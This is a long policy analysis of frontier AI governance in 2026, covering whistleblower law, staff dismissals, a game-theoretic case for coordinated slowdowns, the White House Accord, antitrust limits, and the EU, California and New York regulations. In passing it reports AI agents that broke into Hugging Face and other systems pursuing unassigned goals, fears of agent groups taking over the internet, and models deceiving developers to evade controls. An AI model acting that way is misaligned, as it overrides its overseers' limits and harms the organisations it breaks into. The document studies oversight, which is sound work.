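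The press called Coxon a whistleblower, but his main charge was about where the whole industry was heading, and he did not need secret documents to make it. Whistleblower law does little for someone in that position. It does not replace the shares he gave up, a sacrifice most employees would find hard to make. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin gave him another audience by asking him to testify at a hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

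Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger said this in public and stayed at the company. That is better evidence of tolerance for dissent than any written policy, though a senior researcher can probably risk more than a new recruit.

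### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not publish the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR.

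The three researchers describe different circumstances. Korbak was METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

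Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and coordinated with directors and senior executives. They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI never raised this allegation with them.

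Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a written policy that colleagues had been ignoring during a hurried investigation. The letter concedes that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Either way, OpenAI handled the dismissals badly. If it had a strong case, it could have given each researcher written reasons and a chance to answer them, and told the remaining staff what contact with outsiders it allows. Without these steps, cautious employees will avoid evaluators altogether.

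OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document with outside researchers for comment, as colleagues often did. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had earlier received a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. An independent review before dismissal would help in such cases. The Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence against any safety employee management wanted to dismiss and hear from the employee privately. It would not need a veto, since dismissing a safety researcher is sometimes justified.

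### Who the law covers

No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn of a danger that is still legal. The main protections come from California, the European Union and US securities law.

| Law | Who it protects | Which concerns qualify | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees |
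| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | Varies by country; includes compensation and interim relief |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected securities fraud and related offences | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | AI companies' staff | Breaches of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger even if it is legal | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

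Under SB 53, a danger is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below it, so an employee who had foreseen the break-in would have had to argue that the same agents could do something far worse. But SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's other rules, one of which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Proving that a company skipped a promised test is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is likely.

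The narrow definition of an employee is probably a more serious weakness. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The definition may exclude contractors, as well as engineers who train models but have no formal safety role. SB 53 also protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who supervise the employee or can investigate the problem. METR is none of these, so even if everything Korbak says is true, this part of the law would probably not protect what he told METR.

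The rules on proof are more favorable to employees. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This matters because companies nearly always have another explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody outside the company could prove retaliation in such a case.

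EU law covers more people and goes further on disclosure. Employees can go straight to a public authority, or to the press if official channels have failed to act or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. A qualifying disclosure is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. It is unclear how far this helps someone in a San Francisco office, because national courts would have to decide whether the law applied.

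Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its American employees from retaliation if they report a reasonable belief that the company is misleading investors about a model's safety. OpenAI's employees do not have that protection while the company is private.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close the biggest gap by protecting employees who report serious dangers that break no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposal, which would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

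### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send alerts. If the mistake was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports,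 recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

These numbers show that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. They do not show how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons at once, or how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

If OpenAI's staff had reported both early signs of the Hugging Face break-in to an AI counterpart of the body that collects pilots' reports, an analyst there might have connected them. But anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without a name is hard to trace, whereas perhaps five people know about a particular AI test. To protect the people who report, the body would have to combine reports from several companies and delay some of its alerts.

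The FAA's waiver also covers only government penalties, while AI staff mainly fear penalties from their employer. Many US airlines deal with this through separate agreements in which the airline, the FAA and usually the union review reports together, and the airline promises not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report. AI companies could make the same promise. It should cover an engineer who reports closing an alert too quickly as well as one who reports a colleague for doing so, since the engineer who made the mistake usually knows more about it.

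### Secrets and mistaken alarms

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets, since a public warning could reveal how to steal a model or make a weapon, and a right to publish anything in good faith would be useful to a spy. US trade secrets law already gives employees immunity if they confidentially tell the government or a lawyer about a suspected breach of the law. Extending this immunity to reports of serious but legal dangers would protect more warnings without making more secrets public. It could also cover approved evaluators, provided they had to keep what they learned confidential.

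Some employees who raise concerns will be mistaken. In 2022 Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, for breaking its confidentiality rules after he published conversations with its LaMDA chatbot, which he believed was sentient. Most experts disagreed. Most whistleblower laws protect employees whose belief was reasonable, even if it proves wrong, because nobody can be sure in advance. Mistaken reports still take time to check, and an accusation can harm an innocent colleague in the meantime. Confidential reporting reduces both problems because an expert can dismiss a weak report before anyone's name or product appears in the news.

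### When employees act together

Hundreds of employees can threaten to leave, which gives them power that one employee supplying information through a hotline does not have. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

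Employees used the same power in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, and at Anthropic their votes could one day help the founders overrule the trust. A large group of employees is not necessarily better informed than a board, and most of those who signed the 2023 letter had not seen the evidence against Altman. Refusing to sign in front of colleagues is also hard, even for someone who, like Mira Murati, had supplied some of that evidence.

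Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation by their employer, but not from their colleagues' anger. A board that expects to rely on an employee's evidence should keep the source confidential for as long as it fairly can, and look for documents that can support the case without that person. If staff want to express confidence in a leader, an independent firm could run a secret ballot after the board has explained its decision.

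## Agreements between rival companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition with 1,171 signatures from across the frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Those who signed included 394 OpenAI employees, among them chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Boards, trusts and safety committees each restrain only one company, so even a check that works perfectly may let a less careful rival take the lead.

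### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The values below are invented and cover everything each company cares about, including profit and the risk of a disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is worth 1 more to A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they would get 3 each if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows on its own drops from 2 to 1, and the frontier keeps moving at its rival's pace.

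An agreement to slow down helps only if breaking it carries a penalty. Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects a breach and *F* the penalty, in the same units as the table. A company that cheats expects to lose *p* × *F*, so cheating leaves it worse off once *p* × *F* is greater than 1. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty has to be more than 4; if it is 80 per cent, the penalty has to be more than 1.25. Without a penalty, even perfect monitoring doesn't deter cheating.

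Even without a fine, a company that breaks its word may lose customers or staff, and its rival may stop cooperating. Suppose a breach is always discovered and both companies race in every later round. The company that cheats gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in each later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If each round has a chance *d* of being followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), so cheating leaves the company worse off on average if *d* is above one half. Rivals can cooperate for a long time on this basis without a court or regulator. But cooperation breaks down if one company expects to get so far ahead in a single round that its rival's later reaction won't matter, which is a real possibility if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

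### What the numbers leave out

The game assumes that both companies see the danger in the same way and still prefer to race alone. Suppose instead that both think a lone racer could easily lose control of its system, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5. Each would then rather slow if the other slows (3 against 2.5), though each would still race if the other raced (2 against 1). Each needs only proof that the other is slowing, so monitoring is enough without any penalty. But this works only if both companies hold that belief. If B still values racing alone at 4, B races, and A then does better by racing too.

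A third company can also stay out of the agreement and catch up while the members wait. It may be a start-up or a company in a country whose government has no interest in joining. The more companies stay out, the less the members gain by slowing down, and the shorter the delay they can risk.

Slowing down can also take several forms, though the table implies it is a single choice. A company could release models less often while training them just as fast, or train smaller models while using them more heavily for research. Unless the agreement defines what it limits, nobody can say whether a company has broken it.

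### The September pacing plan

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) was the most detailed proposal for a slowdown from the head of a frontier company. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

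Amodei did not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who has committed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices | Anthropic and OpenAI, by public promise |
| Coordination among democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody, as far as limits go |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments | Nobody; this depends on governments |

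Nolan reports that Amodei would begin the third step with agreements that serve everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The heads of three rival laboratories responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Only Altman made a specific promise, which was to match the evaluators.

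Neither company's promise is a contract that a rival could enforce. The promises may still have some legal weight, since a company that falsely tells customers or investors it is keeping one can be liable for deceiving them. But that liability would cover only the lie, so a company could avoid it by openly abandoning its promise to slow down.

Amodei also accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed further, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them. This is a serious constraint, because a lead is hard to measure and each company can interpret it to suit its plans. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, used the same concern about China to argue against slowing at all. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would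 know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can influence its rivals without an agreement. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become "much more interested" in them. In the game, each recruit that a reckless company loses slightly reduces its payoff of 4 from racing alone.

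This is Amodei's own account, but it is plausible and fits OpenAI's matching promise on evaluators. However, OpenAI's later terms with its evaluators were narrower than Anthropic's, so rivals may copy the part of a practice that recruits notice and leave out the more demanding part. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The same essay outlines legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, which suggests that he does not expect companies' example alone to be enough.

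### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company was worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

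The idea is good because it would end the race when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A leader that knew its closest rivals would join it could take its time. But for this to work, most of the leading companies would have to make the same promise, and no other frontier company is known to have done so.

OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the clause, so it probably still stands as a statement of intent, but it has little force beyond that. It does not legally bind the commercial company, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. If the people making that judgement decided that the clause applied, they would have to tell investors that the company was about to give up its main business. The closest OpenAI has publicly come to joining a rival was in November 2023, when it briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic,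 but those talks arose from the fight over Altman's dismissal rather than from the charter.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop their own models and supply computing to companies that did. No developer based outside the United States signed.

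The text takes up about a page. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers of controls and auditing".

| Layer | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
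| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three, receive their reports, and make sure problems get fixed |

This arrangement is close to how banks divide responsibility, and it would fix some weaknesses in the companies' own frameworks. It covers training as well as release. The internal team and the outside auditor both report to directors, so the board does not have to rely on an executive alone to learn about a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees. At Meta and SpaceX, where one founder controls the board, such a committee would be independent only as long as the founder allowed it.

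The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord mentions that governments might eventually make its measures law, and the signatories committed to them either way.

None of the four commitments requires anyone to slow down, and ignoring them carries no penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Its supporters disagree about what it is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety and credited Trump for this.

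### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord originally had no dates. A government task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list that the White House published. The task force had adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

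| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

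These dates make it easier to detect a company that has done nothing. Anyone will be able to ask in January who the auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. The five commitments do not cover how much access the auditor gets, who may read the findings, or what happens if the findings are poor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

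The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the auditor could start work with nothing to audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, so the auditor could later approve a company for meeting standards that the company had set low. The task force could easily improve on this by asking the six companies to adopt a common minimum and to publish their auditors' terms.

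### When rivals may cooperate

Companies that agree to slow down AI development together take on a legal risk they would not face by competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The table shows how the law probably applies to common kinds of cooperation on AI safety.

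| What the companies do | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about an attack or a dangerous model behaviour | Low risk, if they leave out prices, customers and launch plans |
| Write a common safety test | Usually lawful, unless they use it to shut out competitors |
| Jointly ask Congress to slow everyone down | The constitutional right to petition generally protects this |
| Delay a model, with each company deciding alone | Lawful |
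| Agree with each other to delay models or limit training | High risk without government authority |

Sharing warnings between rival companies is well established. In 2014 the US competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats in their models.

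An agreement to delay is quite different, and may be illegal even if the companies mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and held that only Congress could make such an exception. AI companies that agreed to delay for safety would be making a similar argument.

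Competition authorities have also pursued companies for holding back technology. In 1969 US car makers settled a case in which the government accused them of agreeing to delay pollution controls, though they did not admit doing so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. AI companies would say that their agreements were different because they prevented a harm rather than holding back a public benefit. A court might accept that distinction, but companies could not count on it.

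In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged slowdown as a possible harm to paying subscribers. The case relies almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver from competition law, that Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal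 risk.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. Courts require more than similar behaviour, and three executives praising a rival's essay is much less than agreeing on a date or a limit. Working together for several weeks is better evidence, but they may have discussed only safety methods. The case could still discourage cooperation whoever wins, because a losing defendant pays three times the damage and any internal email about slowing down might end up in court.

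The game suggests that the companies risk more than a few lawsuits under competition law. An agreement to slow needs monitoring and penalties to survive, and competition lawyers look for exactly these features when they suspect a cartel. Each company's payoff also rises from 2 to 3 when both slow, and a court would want to know why. The gain could come from a lower risk of disaster, or from spending less on new products while customers pay the same price, and the companies cannot be trusted to tell the court which it is.

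Official involvement would therefore help, but informal approval is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along, so the Accord's regular meetings do not give the signatories immunity. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable letter does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against competition claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic supplies, but nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI.

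Companies in Europe cannot ask for comparable permission. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The only informal protection the EU has since created for standards among competitors concerns sustainability.

### Do pledges without penalties work?

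The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and the vice president defended this position on the day of the Accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The approach has some merit, because frontier models change faster than legislation and the companies understand them far better than officials do. Trump himself said that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, considered an earlier congressional report on AI already obsolete. Six companies can sign an agreement in a day and improve it a few months later, which is an obvious advantage when Congress has not managed to write a law.

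Critics reply that the companies can abandon an agreement as quickly as they adopt it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race would reduce the risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors, who sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn to eventually apply for jobs there.

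Karpf's objection is right if the companies are in the first game, where each gains by cheating unless somebody punishes it. It is too strong if their leaders are as frightened as they say, because evaluators could then give each company the proof it needs. METR, despite its limited independence, has published criticism of Anthropic, so evaluators can provide some of that proof. But nobody can check executives' private beliefs, and a new chief executive may hold different ones, so it would be reckless to rely on an arrangement that works only if everyone is sincere.

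Evidence from other industries mostly supports the critics. American chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and did not expel members that fell short, so it may have attracted companies that mainly wanted a better reputation.

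The nuclear power industry did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors compare plants and tell chief executives how their own plants compare with the others. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left within months. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes much of the institute's influence to the regulator's backing. The utilities also share an insurer that takes the inspections seriously, and they know that an accident at one plant could close them all.

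AI companies have a similar common interest, since a disaster at one would probably bring harsh rules for the rest, but they do not yet have the regulator or the insurer. Their record on an earlier set of promises is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about commitments made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security.

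### Incumbents writing their own rules

The companies that signed the Accord will also write the standards under it. Even in good faith, they could choose rules that suit their own size and methods, such as an audit that costs a tiny share of Google's budget but half of a small laboratory's. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and has little reason to support any standard that reduces demand for them.

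In August the leading developers met at the White House and agreed to an earlier voluntary framework, which the government did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaints that smaller laboratories already had before the Accord. The Accord is public, but companies that cannot read the earlier framework will find it difficult to follow, let alone object to.

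People with very different politics share this suspicion. Sacks, who belonged to the administration's circle, warned of regulatory capture, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Amodei's company was ahead when he proposed slowing down, and a slowdown tends to keep the leader in front. His argument could still be right, since the leading company is also best placed to see what is coming, but his company's interest in the outcome means that someone else should decide how long a delay lasts and which companies it covers.

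The signatories could reduce the problem themselves by publishing the minutes of their meetings, letting smaller developers and independent researchers take part, and inviting a competition official to attend. Basing requirements on a model's capability rather than the company's size would spare small laboratories that aren't building anything dangerous. Any permission to agree on delays should expire after a year or so unless the government renews it, because companies that are used to not competing will rarely ask for the permission to end.

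## Laws and regulators

The White House Accord has no penalties, but the companies that signed it also have some legal duties. Three statutes deal specifically with developers of frontier models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mostly require companies to assess risks, publish safety information and report incidents. Only the EU's law lets officials take a model off the market, and none of the three clearly lets them stop a training run.

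| | Decisions it covers | What the company must do | Who checks | Can an outsider halt the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly release in the EU | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes for sale in the EU; probably not for training or purely internal use |
| SB 53 (California) | Release and, to some extent, internal use | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | No |
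| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | No |
| US federal law | None specifically | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Perhaps, through a court order, but nobody has tried |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

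Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. A company that signs decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and promises not to go on developing, releasing or using a model that exceeds that level. The company makes this judgement itself, but must send its reasoning to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

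The code also requires signatories to specify who oversees severe risks at board level, which executives manage them, who supports and monitors those executives, and who gives the board assurance that the whole system works. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money and computing power. As Gomez and colleagues point out, companies can use either internal auditors or an outside firm for the assurance work. Requiring companies to assign these roles is useful because a regulator can ask who holds each one and easily see if any are unfilled.

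Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies that haven't signed the code still have to obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk) then allows it to require a company to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales. A company might accept that to avoid a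 three-month delay, so the power to order a model's withdrawal probably matters more than the fine.

If a company in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, which may turn out to be its most useful power. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its own policy to drop its promise to pause. It could not have done so if the Commission had made that promise binding.

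In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it improved its privacy notices and age checks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian software developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around blocks. The order changed OpenAI's behaviour and disrupted developers' work only briefly. But ChatGPT kept running in other countries, so a similar order would offer little protection against a model that could escape its developer's control.

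### The EU's first investigations

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

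The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, though lawmakers were unlikely to have had in mind a test that reached the real world by accident. The Commission has a stronger case over models that a company later sells, because under its guidelines the duties start with the main training run. That argument would not cover the unsold research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

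If the Commission loses this argument, the EU regulator will be able to recall a finished AI model but will have no authority over it earlier, when the model is most likely to escape.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved in it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

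A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have been able to argue that the Hugging Face break-in met neither condition.

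The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The law is valuable mainly because it makes a company's published promises legally binding. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models rated High in hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The attorney general is not known to have brought a case. If companies can escape a duty because they worded it unclearly, they have a reason to write unclearly, so regulators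 should be able to demand clearer wording.

California had considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

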